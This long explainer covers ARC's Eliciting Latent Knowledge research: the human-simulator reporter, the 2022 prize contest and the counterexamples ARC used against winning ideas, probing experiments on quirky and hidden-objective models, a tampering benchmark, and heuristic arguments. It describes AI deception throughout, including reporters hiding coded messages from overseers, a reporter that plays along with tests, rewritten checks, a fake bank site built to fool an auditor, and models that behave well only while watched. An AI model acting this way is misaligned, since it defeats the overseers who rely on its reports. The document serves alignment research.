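The reporter can cheat by sending coded messages. It might encode information useful to the second model in its choice of phrasing, or in arbitrary answers to questions people can't check. Developers could standardize the phrasing and require the answers to be consistent with each other. But the Alignment Research Center points out that this still leaves details that no observation settles, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Developers could exclude questions about the moon, but when tampering is possible, whether it has occurred may also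 be a detail that no observation settles, and the reporter could use its answer to that question as part of the code.

Rewarding the reporter for being useful to a person doesn't work either. Someone trying to predict the video would do better with the human simulator, which already has the predicted video and describes a world in which that person would expect what the video shows.

Inconsistency across cases can reveal the human simulator even when each answer looks reasonable. Christiano and colleagues imagined an innocent-looking action, such as repeatedly reading the same memory location, that the predictor correctly predicts will lead to camera tampering 49% of the time. The vault also has a 1% chance of actually stopping the thief, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People don't know about the trick and give tampering and a successful defense a 1% chance each.

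When the diamond looks safe, a person would think tampering and a safe diamond equally likely explanations. Across all the cases with this action, the human simulator reports tampering about 25% of the time and a safe diamond about 25% of the time, but almost never both together. If the two were unrelated, both would be true in about 6% of cases. The direct translator's answers show no such pattern in this example, because tampering is unrelated to whether the defense succeeds. Developers could penalize the unexplained correlation in the human simulator's answers.

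A clever enough bad reporter could look for these correlations and adjust its answers to hide them. This takes extra computation, but the amount might depend mostly on the human network, so if the predictor is large enough, the bad reporter could still use less computation than honest translation. The ARC report called this argument "very far from watertight".

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was most excited about asking why a reporter's answers are consistent. The direct translator's answers are consistent because of structure in the predictor, while the human simulator's are consistent largely because it searches for a consistent story. ARC couldn't yet define "reason" precisely, and its attempt to do so led to its work on heuristic arguments, which it later called central to its approach to ELK.

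### Only straightforward questions

In its contest announcement, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) said it wanted the reporter to honestly answer "straightforward" questions, whose correct answer is unambiguous and known to the model. ARC doesn't ask the reporter to settle difficult questions of philosophy. A failure story counts only if the model understands the question and gives a clearly wrong answer while knowing better. Correctly predicting the effects of an event while denying that the event happened is a good sign that the model knows better.

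Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of knowledge and didn't expect one until somebody solved the problem. They relied on human judgment, which was enough because each method they considered failed in a case nobody would dispute. For example, a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake has clearly stolen it. But if someone replaced its carbon atoms one by one over many years, people could reasonably disagree about whether the original diamond was still there, so ARC would set that case aside.

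The AI's answers need to be right about why things look as they do. An AI that models the world as constantly changing fields should still tell a person that this is the same chair they sat on a minute ago. If somebody has swapped it for an identical one, the AI must not say that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. But it doesn't have to explain how the swap worked, or teach germ theory to someone who believes in miasma.

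Narrow ELK misses some real dangers. In one example, a person watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant manipulator and five years later devotes their life to making paperclips. Nothing in between looks wrong to them, so narrow ELK wouldn't warn them. Christiano and colleagues hoped to address such cases separately by comparing the person's possible futures. If almost every other advertisement would have left them indifferent to paperclips, the one unusual outcome probably shouldn't count for much. They thought it would take much more work to find out whether this approach was viable.

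### What an overseer would gain

With a working reporter, the vault's owner could reject plans that involve tampering and still benefit from plans too complicated to understand. The same approach might extend to a general-purpose AI, even though nobody can straightforwardly ask it whether a plan is good for humanity.

Christiano and colleagues suggested that people could judge possible futures one day at a time. A person could ask the AI whether, under some plan, they will be alive, fed and unharmed tomorrow. They would then choose which version of tomorrow's self they would trust to make the next decision. That future self would choose a successor in the same way, and so on. People living now could leave decisions about the far future to later and hopefully wiser versions of themselves. The AI would mainly have to keep them safe and preserve their options.

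This is difficult because the AI has to predict what each of these people would choose, many steps ahead. The report expresses hope that this is feasible, because an unaligned AI with long-term plans would similarly have to predict how future copies of itself would use the resources it gathers now.

If this worked, it would produce a reward that people could safely let a powerful AI maximize. It wouldn't by itself stop an AI that behaved well during training from seizing power afterwards. But that problem also involves two systems with the same training score, only one of which is honest, so Christiano and colleagues thought the same techniques would probably help.

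### Would real networks do this?

The main objection is that these failures may not occur in real networks. Such networks might use concepts much like ours, and training on easy questions might be enough to produce honest reporters. Christiano and colleagues also thought it possible that language models reason mostly with human concepts, and ARC told contestants that its bad cases "may or may not come up in practice".

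Nobody expects a real predictor to be a Bayes net, either, but the report argues that a method that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to work on a messy mixture that includes it. Christiano had earlier defended his unrealistic failure stories in much the same way.

Some machine-learning researchers were optimistic for a more specific reason: a system made honest early in training may stay honest, because small adjustments can keep it honest, while becoming dishonest would require a large one. The Alignment Research Center replied that a predictor might develop a second way of predicting the world alongside the first. In the Game of Life, it might start by tracking moving objects and later begin to track individual cells. An honest reporter would suddenly need a whole new set of rules for translating what the predictor knows about cells, even while the cells contributed only a little to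 the predictions. Adding a human simulator for that part might be easier, which would leave a reporter that is honest about only some of the predictor's knowledge.

These replies show that failure is possible but give little evidence of how likely it is. Deciding whether to trust a particular reporter requires evidence about which kinds of reporter gradient descent tends to produce, and neither the counterexamples nor the theorems of Friedl and colleagues provide it.

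The similarity between networks and people could also make both the direct translator and the human simulator easier to learn, and it isn't obvious which it would help more. A model trained on human writing may well have concepts close to ours, so the direct translator would need a simpler mapping between the two. But the model would also represent people's beliefs very well, and a reporter could easily reuse that representation to become a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues thought such reuse almost inevitable if developers trained the predictor and reporter together.

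The report also describes what the researchers would do if they were given a powerful AI with little warning. They would train many reporters, using different data and penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if even one reporter described tampering. A bad reporter would most likely say what a person would have said, so an alarm that no person would have raised deserves attention. They thought this might plausibly work for ontology identification but would almost certainly fail in large enough models that run their own learning or planning processes internally.

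Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%, the top of the range he had given earlier that year for worst-case alignment as a whole. He estimated a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change ARC's picture of the problem.

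## What did the 2022 prize contest find, and what did experimenters do with the problem?

In January 2022, a few weeks after publishing its report, ARC offered outsiders between $5,000 and $50,000 for a promising way to train an honest reporter. ARC had two people at the time, and according to Karnofsky's *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022), the contest was mostly a way to find others it might hire.

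### What an entry had to do

An entry had to describe a training strategy precisely enough for someone to implement it, but it didn't have to solve ELK. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would pay $5,000 for any strategy that survived all the counterexamples it had published, so that ARC would have to imagine a new scenario to break it. The top prize was for an idea that ARC hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. Entrants could also argue that some of ARC's pessimistic assumptions were impossible or contradicted each other.

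ARC listed nine of these assumptions. Several came from the report, such as the assumption that honest translation can be arbitrarily complicated and slow while imitating a person stays easy. The last three were about tampering. The predictor may forecast tampering even when nothing looks suspicious to people. People may be unable to discover it afterwards, because the thief could have rewired the cameras and controls to a convincing simulation. And people may see nothing in common between this undetectable tampering and the clumsy kind they know how to catch.

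ARC also advised entrants to assume that "you get what you train for". If a strategy rewarded a certain score, entrants should expect a model that picked its answers to maximize that score, and explain why the strategy would work anyway. If several people submitted similar ideas, ARC might post a counterexample that later entrants also had to address. ARC paid $11,000 to four people for ideas they had proposed before the contest began.

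### The winners

In the first round, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. It awarded $70,000 to eight people by its count, but its list names only seven, with Jacob Hilton appearing twice. The largest award, $20,000, went to Sam Marks. ARC would have given Karnofsky $15,000, but he couldn't accept a prize because he sat on its board.

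By the end of the contest in February, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had received 197 proposals. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. ARC didn't say whether this includes the first $70,000, but it almost certainly does, because ARC gave the figure as the total for January and February, and its final list of winners includes Marks and most of the others from the first round. If so, the later awards came to $204,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and the largest was well below the $50,000 on offer.

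No entry solved ELK. The winning proposals had survived the old counterexamples, but ARC then described a way each family of winning ideas could fail. The table counts each team once. Karnofsky appears in two families because ARC listed his ideas even though it couldn't pay him.

| Idea | Winners listed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the reporter for being useful to another AI | 16 | The reporter sends coded messages |
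| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter depends on | 6 | Knowing what people will believe can take less information than knowing the truth |
| Train a series of reporters for ever stronger predictors | 3 | The predictor develops a second way of predicting the world |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | 2 | The compression itself simulates a person |
| Require answers to change gradually | 1 | The predictor's activations don't change gradually with the world |
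| Use the reporter to alter the predictor's beliefs | 1 | The reporter watches for the alteration and plays along |

ARC gave honorable mentions to proposals it could defeat without making new assumptions. Some people proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary a lot, because a reporter that simulates a human gives the same answers whenever the video looks the same. But such a reporter could use the predictor's activations to choose randomly among the situations a person would think possible.

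Other entrants wanted to penalize any reporter that is easy to convert into a predictor of human behavior. ARC replied that the reporter might contain a scrambled simulation of a person that gives the right outputs but is useless for any other purpose.

### Three ideas and how ARC broke them

Marks won his prize for requiring **continuity**, which developers could enforce by penalizing a reporter for changing its answers a lot when the world has changed only a little. Suppose the thief with the screen puts it up faster on each attempt, taking one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two camera frames. Little has changed since the ninth attempt, so the direct translator gives nearly the same answers. But the human simulator, which reported a theft the first nine times, abruptly reports that the diamond is safe.

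Using this penalty requires measuring how much the world has changed, and the obvious way is to compare the predictor's activations. But if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" reverses a fact while barely changing the activations. Honest answers would then change abruptly, and the human simulator might look smoother. Developers could try to make the predictor represent the world more continuously, but nobody knows whether that is possible in general. Even in ordinary physics, a slight change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change its position a few seconds later. ARC hadn't found any version of continuity that reliably favored the direct translator.

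Abram Demski proposed testing the reporter by intervening on the predictor. A person asks whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and the reporter answers "yes". To show what would follow if the answer were "no", the computer finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter answer "no", then reruns everything in the predictor that depends on what changed. The person asks more questions and judges whether the answers are consistent. If the reporter is honest, the change should be equivalent to moving the diamond, and the predictor will compute the consequences.

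In ARC's counterexample, the reporter monitors one fixed part of the predictor's calculation. As long as that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a person watching the video. If something has altered it, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded instruction, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and simulates a person who supposes that. Sending the code takes a much smaller change than moving the diamond, so the computer will choose the code. The answers will then be fully consistent, because they describe a single story that a person would find plausible.

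The third idea, **compression**, came from Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer and from an entrant known only as P. A separate model would compress the predictor's state into a summary detailed enough to answer many questions but not to reconstruct the video. Without the video, it should be harder for the reporter to predict what a person watching it would believe.

However, the model that writes the summary still has the video, so it could work out what a person would believe and record only that. This takes less space than an honest summary because it leaves out whatever means nothing to people. ARC was unsure whether any computer could do this efficiently, since the simplest method requires going through every possible world. It called the idea that one could an additional pessimistic assumption, and admitted that the scheme "really does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder". In practice,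 ARC expected the best compression to be honest in some places and to imitate people in others.

One variant in the most popular family has a different weakness. *ELK contest submission* (Krakovna, Kumar and Varma, 2022) proposes making the predictor rely on the reporter's output to make predictions. A human simulator would discard more of the model's knowledge than a direct translator would, which would make the predictions worse, so training would favor honest translation. But the proposal also changes how developers train the predictor. A predictor that has to express its knowledge in human concepts may predict less well, which would be an alignment tax.

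### What ARC got for its money

The number and quality of the proposals surprised ARC, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and it said it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

The entrants had all started from the same long report, along with guidance about which directions ARC thought promising, so they were likely to search in similar places. Their convergence is therefore only weak evidence that people had found most of the natural ideas and that none of them worked. ARC also admitted to many fuzzy judgments and slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest, so failing to win is not much evidence against an idea.

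In a discussion of the results, an ARC researcher wrote that nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick but hadn't revealed a fundamental obstacle. The researcher put the chance of a worst-case solution at about one in three, compared with the 50% Christiano had given in December.

The contest looks more successful as a way of finding people. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that makes grants for projects such as AI safety, paid for a retreat where winners could meet professional researchers. *April 2023*, the fund's grant report (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists $72,000 for the retreat, although its detailed write-up gives $54,543. Bergal thought the case for the grant was straightforward, because winning suggested that someone could contribute to alignment and retreats had a strong record of getting people more involved.

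The fund also supported some winners individually. Hoagy Cunningham received $20,000 to work on preventing hidden codes, a problem his family of proposals had failed to overcome. Simon Skade received $35,625 for three months of independent study, and Marks received $26,000 to review alignment research agendas with two other people. Marks, Cunningham and Jermyn later worked at Anthropic, and Hilton joined ARC.

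ARC can't take credit for all the winners' later work. Demski and Victoria Krakovna were already alignment researchers, at MIRI and DeepMind respectively. Nobody knows what the other winners would have done without the contest.

### A smaller contest about matrices

ARC tried again in May 2023 with two questions that required no knowledge of alignment. *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 for an answer to either one. Both concern positive semidefinite matrices, which are symmetric square tables of numbers *B* for which *v*ᵀ*Bv* is at least zero for every list of numbers *v*.

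The first question is whether an algorithm, given *m* entries of an *n* × *n* matrix, including the whole diagonal, can tell in roughly *nm* steps if the other entries can be filled in to make the matrix positive semidefinite. The second is whether an algorithm, given a full matrix *A* and *m* entries of the product *AA*ᵀ, can find a positive semidefinite matrix that agrees with those entries, again in roughly *nm* steps. *AA*ᵀ itself is such a matrix, but calculating all of it takes too long when *m* is small.

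ARC wanted a fast way to estimate quantities such as the variance of a neural network's output. The quantity *v*ᵀ*AA*ᵀ*v* is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and ARC hoped for a method whose estimates would never be negative either. The two questions come from one of the simplest cases in which ARC didn't know how to do this quickly.

Nobody solved either problem. In *Matrix completion prize results*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced three partial prizes of $500 and concluded that it had probably not overlooked a simple solution. ARC guessed that an algorithm's running time would have to grow polynomially with the required precision, rather than logarithmically as it had wanted. Angell (2024), a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, then published algorithms of the slower, polynomial kind.

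The failure helped persuade ARC to relax its requirement. Eric Neyman, an ARC researcher, had also proved that no fast method could meet a related requirement unless P = PP, an equality in complexity theory that is widely disbelieved. So ARC stopped insisting that an estimate be nonnegative for every *v* at once. It would accept an estimate that might be negative for some *v* as long as nobody had noticed, provided the estimate changed when someone supplied a proof for that *v*.

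This lesson cost only $1,500. The mathematical question was precise enough that when people failed to answer it, ARC could see which property was causing the difficulty. ARC launched another contest in 2026, on estimating the behavior of random networks, and Wu announced at least $100,000 in prizes.

### Looking for the truth without labels

In 2022 and 2023, other researchers used language models to investigate what real networks tend to do. Their experiments made ELK measurable, though they are now dated because the models were far weaker than those of 2026.

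Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to extract a model's knowledge without labelling any answers as correct. They took a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and gave the model two versions, one answered "yes" and the other "no". They recorded the model's activations for each version, then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to give each version a probability of being true.

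With no correct answers to learn from, the probe had to be consistent instead. If *p*(yes) and *p*(no) are its probabilities for the two versions, training minimizes the average of

[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by assigning 50% to everything, so the second term penalizes uncertain probabilities. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Before training, Burns and colleagues also subtracted the average activation of the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and did the same for "no", so that the probe wouldn't simply detect which word came last.

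They tested the probes on six models and ten sets of questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had seen most of the questions in training. On the other five, the probes were right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias toward one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%.

A more interesting test for ELK put wrongly answered questions before the real one to mislead the models. This had little effect on most of them. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe on its activations was still right 83.8% of the time, so the probe could recover some right answers that the model didn't give.

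But many things besides truth are consistent in this way. A probe that reports what a typical person believes scores just as well as an honest one if people are confident that one version is true and the other false. This is the human simulator again, and nothing in the formula excludes it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a related weakness that *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) had exposed. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, which is the wording of the answer, but the next most prominent difference may not be what the model knows.

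### Models that err on cue

A better test needs a model that has learned to find the right answer but reliably gives a wrong one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained such models at EleutherAI, a research group that releases its models openly, and described them in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular mistake when it contained "Bob". When checking additions, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers used eight models and 12 sets of questions to produce 96 quirky models.

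They trained probes with Alice in the prompt and only on easy questions, where people could be confident of the labels. Then they tested the probes on hard questions with Bob in the prompt. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. The best method scored 0.79. Probes fitted to Bob's own answers scored 0.53, and probes trained on the correct answers to Alice's questions scored 0.87, so the best method recovered about 75% of the difference between those two scores. It recovered 89% when the questions were no harder than those in training.

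This is encouraging, because the probes could have learned to predict what the model was about to say, which always matched the truth when Alice was in the prompt. Probes on the network's later layers sometimes did learn to do this, but probes on the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth when Bob appeared. The researchers also built a detector that flagged Bob's answers as abnormal, with a score of 0.95.

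The method of Burns and colleagues did worse, recovering 54% of the difference when Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy questions. A method without labels is attractive because developers can also train it on questions nobody can answer, but this one recovered only 15% when the researchers included all the questions. It was also sensitive to wording. For one model, Mistral 7B, it recovered 67% when every prompt had the same format and nothing when the researchers mixed at least ten formats. The best method with labels dropped only from 87% to 83%.

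### Diamonds in Python

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, turned ARC's vault into a benchmark. Nate Thomas, who had shared an ELK prize with Beth Barnes, was one of the researchers. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) represents the vault as a list in the programming language Python, containing only a diamond. A protector and a robber each run code. Three checks then look for something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as a diamond, and the word "Diamond" in a printout of the vault.

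In one example, the protector adds a rock that is as hard as a diamond and rewrites the other two checks so that they always pass. The robber takes the diamond, and all three checks still pass.

The researchers first trained a language model to predict the results of the checks. They then tried to turn it into a detector of missing diamonds, using 5,000 simple examples without tampering and 20,000 harder ones. In 10% of the harder examples, the checks succeeded although the diamond was gone, but the detector's training data had no labels marking these examples. A detector could easily learn to predict whether the checks would succeed, which wouldn't help it detect tampering.

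Another set of examples contained stories about an AI told to make a certain profit. In some, the AI earns the money, and in others it builds a fake bank website to fool an auditor. Across the four sets, the researchers' methods mostly did better than simple alternatives but could still be improved a lot.

The task for these detectors was easier than the one ARC set its contestants. People wrote every trick in the Python vault by hand, so anyone who read the code carefully could work out where the diamond was. Roger and colleagues also gave informal reasons why tampering might have a distinctive structure. ARC's contestants couldn't count on people recognizing any such structure.

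### A model with a hidden objective

By 2025 researchers were testing whether people could uncover a language model's hidden objective without knowing in advance what to look for. At Anthropic, Marks, Ameisen, Batson and colleagues trained a model to have such an objective. They first taught it about supposed flaws in reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training. One flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained the model to exploit these flaws.

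Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Those three could look inside the network and search its training data. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies.

This is closer to the situation an overseer would face than a list of yes-no questions. The quirky models' mistakes followed a fixed rule and the experimenters knew exactly which answers to check, whereas here the teams had to discover that something was wrong and work out what it was. Still, people had invented the secret and could describe it in a sentence, so the teams could recognize it when they found it.

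### Where nobody has an answer key

All these experiments leave out the mismatch between human concepts and the AI's own. Their questions are about capitals, sums, film reviews and objects in a list, which the models may well represent much as people do. A probe's success at finding the truth about capital cities is little evidence that any simple probe could translate concepts that people don't have.

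The same gap affects tools that turn a network's internal activity into text. These tools are reporters in ARC's sense, and their makers can directly check a description only when they already have some idea of what the activity means.

A test that works on average also gives little protection against a model whose training rewards defeating it. Thomas Larsen raised this problem when he evaluated a $167,480 grant to four researchers who wanted to extend the work of Burns and colleagues. According to Bergal and colleagues, he thought that even a good outcome would solve ELK only in the average case, and that the detector would fail if developers trained a model against it. A company might learn that its AI was deceiving people and still be unable to fix it. He supported the grant anyway, partly because evidence of deception could persuade a company to stop before it built something more dangerous.

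Grading the results is another difficulty. Mallen and colleagues point out that if even experts struggled with the questions, experimenters would have no correct answers to compare with the probe's. So they have to use questions that somebody can answer. But in the quirky models, Alice's answers are both true and what a well-informed person would say, so a probe that imitated such a person would get full marks. Researchers can have less knowledgeable people do the training and experts do the grading, which exposes a reporter that imitates the trainers but not one that imitates the experts.

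## What are heuristic arguments, and how could they show what a model knows?

ARC hoped to judge a prediction without an answer key, by looking at how the model arrives at it. In the SmartVault, the predictor usually forecasts footage of a diamond because the diamond will be there. If a thief were going to tape a photo of the diamond to the camera lens, the predictor would forecast the same footage for a different reason. If people could state the usual reason precisely enough for a computer to check, they could notice when that reason didn't apply, even if they didn't know what the thief would do.

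In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) doubted that people could expect formal proofs of even very simple properties of very small networks. They turned to a less rigorous kind of reasoning, which mathematicians use to estimate things they can't prove, and asked whether a computer could check it as it can check a proof.

### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. We can estimate how many pairs lie below one million using the prime number theorem, which implies that a number near *n* is prime with probability about 1/ln *n*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near one million, that is about one in 14. If we don't know how the primality of *n* affects that of *n* + 2, the natural guess is to multiply the two probabilities, which gives 1/(ln *n*)². Summing this over every *n* below one million gives about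 6,250 pairs.

The multiplication relies on the presumption of independence, which treats two things as unrelated until somebody gives a reason to think otherwise. For two uncertain quantities *X* and *Y*, it means estimating the average of *XY* as the average of *X* times the average of *Y*. Christiano and colleagues wanted to find an algorithm that applies this rule, which they didn't present as new. The mathematician Terence Tao had described it in 2012.

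Here there are reasons not to treat *n* and *n* + 2 as unrelated. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but *n* and *n* + 2 are both odd half the time, so the estimate should double. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 in 4/9 of cases, but *n* and *n* + 2 do so in only 3/9, so the estimate then falls by a quarter. Accounting for each larger prime lowers it slightly further.

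| Relationship taken into account | Multiply by | Estimated pairs below one million |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6,247 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 2 | 12,494 |
| Divisibility by 3 | 3/4 | 9,370 |
| Divisibility by 5 | 15/16 | 8,785 |
| Divisibility by 7 | 35/36 | 8,541 |
| Divisibility by all larger primes | about 0.966 | 8,248 |

The true count is 8,169, so the final estimate is about 1% too high. Even if twin primes occurred at random with these probabilities, the count would typically vary by about 90, so an error of 79 is not surprising.

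A bigger worry than chance is that somebody may have missed a relationship. The same first step applied to *n* and *n* + 1 also gives about 6,250 pairs of primes, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The first estimate doesn't reveal this error because its probabilities account only for chance.

Missed relationships can be much harder to spot. Fermat's last theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. For fourth powers, Christiano and colleagues began with a 2.8% chance that a solution exists, and a series of corrections moved this only to values between 1.4% and 2.3%. But for cubes, the same reasoning predicts infinitely many solutions, including about three with numbers up to a million. In fact there are none. Every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a certain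 formula, so if there are no small solutions there can't be any large ones. Anyone who notices this has to revise the probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

### Why not just take samples?

A computer can also estimate a quantity by trying cases at random, which Christiano and colleagues admitted is often more convincing than a heuristic argument. If a circuit outputs 1 on every one of a thousand random inputs, it almost certainly does so on nearly all inputs, and nobody has to worry about having overlooked a key consideration.

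But the samples don't show why the circuit behaves this way. They would be the same if someone had scrambled the wiring until nobody could understand it. An explanation has to use the wiring, and ARC needs such an explanation to tell apart two forecasts that look identical.

Christiano and colleagues called reasoning from samples inductive and wanted a deductive estimator instead. For example, suppose a sum has 2²⁵⁶ terms, each of which people expect to be zero on average, and someone computes a thousand of them and finds that every one is 7. An inductive reasoner will conclude that the other terms are probably 7 too. A deductive estimator adds 7,000 to its estimate and leaves the remaining terms at zero until it gets an argument for why they should be 7.

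This is a poor way to estimate the sum. It makes more sense for an AI that may behave well only while people are testing it, since a thousand good answers are then evidence only about those answers. ARC later included the same restriction in what it calls a mechanistic estimate, which is derived from a model's weights without assuming that unseen behavior resembles sampled behavior.

### An estimator instead of a proof checker

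A proof verifier is a program that checks whether a supposed proof of a statement is valid. If the proof is invalid, the program's output doesn't show whether the statement is true. A heuristic estimator takes a formally stated quantity *Y* and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₘ, and always returns a best guess at the value of *Y*, written *G*(*Y* | π₁, …, πₘ) in later ARC work. With no arguments, it returns a default guess.

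Neither the proof verifier nor the heuristic estimator has to find arguments itself. A single valid proof settles a question, so the verifier never has to weigh proofs against each other. But the estimator has to combine heuristic arguments, because one may raise its estimate while another lowers it.

Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have:

- The estimate of a fixed number is that number.
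- Estimates add up, so the estimate of 2*X* + 3*Y* is twice the estimate of *X* plus three times the estimate of *Y*.
- If someone supplies a proof that a quantity can't be negative, its estimate isn't negative, whatever other arguments come with the proof.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument gives a reason to think *X* and *Y* are related, the estimate of *XY* is the product of their estimates.

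Simple estimators fail to meet these requirements, even though they sound undemanding. For example, an estimator could always guess the midpoint between the highest proven lower bound and the lowest proven upper bound. If nobody can prove anything about two yes-or-no statements, this rule gives a probability of one half to each of the four possible combinations (both true, both false, only the first true, or only the second true). Exactly one combination must hold, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 2. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

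They did not require that more arguments always bring the estimate closer to the truth, though people might expect this. Suppose *A*, *B* and *C* are each either +1 or −1, and someone proves that *A* is +1. The estimate of their sum should rise from 0 to 1. If *B* and *C* both happen to be −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid argument has moved the estimate further from the truth.

Someone who wants to mislead the estimator can look for such arguments. Letting an opponent reply doesn't always help. Christiano and colleagues described an infinite sum in which a third of the terms are +2 and the rest are −1, each multiplied by a slowly shrinking factor. The sum is finite, but if one debater reveals positive terms and the other replies with negative ones, each positive term raises the estimate more than the reply lowers it, and the estimate grows without limit. They thought this problem was probably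 confined to badly behaved quantities. Still, an estimate based on arguments from an untrusted AI would need to account for how the AI chose them.

Earlier researchers had found ways to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. In 2016 MIRI researchers published an algorithm, the logical inductor, that gives more weight to prediction methods that have done well so far. It might give more weight to arguments like the one about twin primes after many of them had succeeded, but it wouldn't identify a good one the first time. ARC wanted to find the rules that make such an argument good.

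### Carrying estimates through a circuit

Christiano and colleagues narrowed the problem by studying circuits, which compute an output by applying simple operations one after another. A neural network is a large circuit of this kind. The task is to estimate a circuit's average output on random inputs.

For example, a circuit might compute (*z*₁ + *z*₂)(1 + *z*₂), where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The simplest method estimates the circuit's average output using only the mean at each step. The first bracket has mean 0 and the second has mean 1, so the estimate is 0 × 1 = 0.

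This is wrong because *z*₂ appears in both brackets. A better method also tracks covariances, which measure how much two quantities rise and fall together. The covariance of the brackets is the variance of *z*₂, which is 1. The mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance, so the new estimate is 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, which is exactly right.

Deeper circuits need more than covariances. Suppose one part of a circuit squares an input to get *w* = *z*², and later parts compute *w*³. The mean of *w* is 1 and its variance is 2, and someone who stops there will estimate the mean of *w*³ as

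mean³ + 3 × mean × variance = 1 + 6 = 7.

The right answer is 15. The missing 8 is the third cumulant of *w*, which measures how lopsided its distribution is. Cumulants are a family of statistics that starts with means and covariances. A cumulant of three variables measures how they vary together beyond what their means and covariances account for, and there are also cumulants of four or more variables. If some of the variables are independent of the rest, the cumulant of the whole group is zero. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, therefore extends the presumption of independence by setting every cumulant it doesn't track to zero.

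In a neural network, each layer adds up weighted signals and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum. The rules for sums are exact, but the nonlinear steps generally need approximation. As Winer describes it, researchers start from the known distribution of the inputs and work out each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, until they reach the output.

A large network has too many cumulants to track them all. A million units form about 500 billion pairs and more than 10¹⁷ triples. So in the simplest version, a heuristic argument is a list of cumulants to track, and a good one picks out the few that matter.

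Leaving some of them out can produce nonsense, however. Let *X*, *Y* and *Z* have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the covariance of *X* and *Y* is 0.9, and so is that of *Y* and *Z*, but nobody has computed the covariance of *X* and *Z*. Cumulant propagation sets it to zero. Its estimate for the average of (*X* − 2*Y* + *Z*)² is then

1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2,

although a square can't be negative. A person would guess that *X* and *Z* are related through *Y*, with a covariance of about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the estimate would then be 0.42.

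Christiano and colleagues knew how to make this repair for covariances, though it slowed the calculation, but the only methods they knew for higher cumulants took exponentially longer. Raising every negative estimate to zero would discard the information behind it, and the estimate of a sum would no longer equal the sum of the estimates. So cumulant propagation had all the properties they wanted except respect for proofs. The matrix problems that ARC offered prizes for in 2023 arose from the same difficulty.

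### An estimator that can't foresee its own errors

ARC looked for further properties that might narrow the search. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected any it could predict.

Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each digit seems equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The digit for √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The next digit is 4, which lowers it to 90. Once all 20 digits are known, the estimate equals the true value, 78.

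Before seeing the digit for √101, the estimator can say that its estimate will change but not in which direction. So if someone asks what it will estimate afterwards, it should answer 90. In general, if Π is a set of arguments and Π′ contains only some of them, then

*G*(*G*(*Y* | Π) | Π′) = *G*(*Y* | Π′).

Probability theory has the same rule for averages, the law of iterated expectations. A second condition, error orthogonality, requires the error in one estimate to be uncorrelated with any other estimate that uses no further arguments. Otherwise a person could improve the first estimate by adding some multiple of the other.

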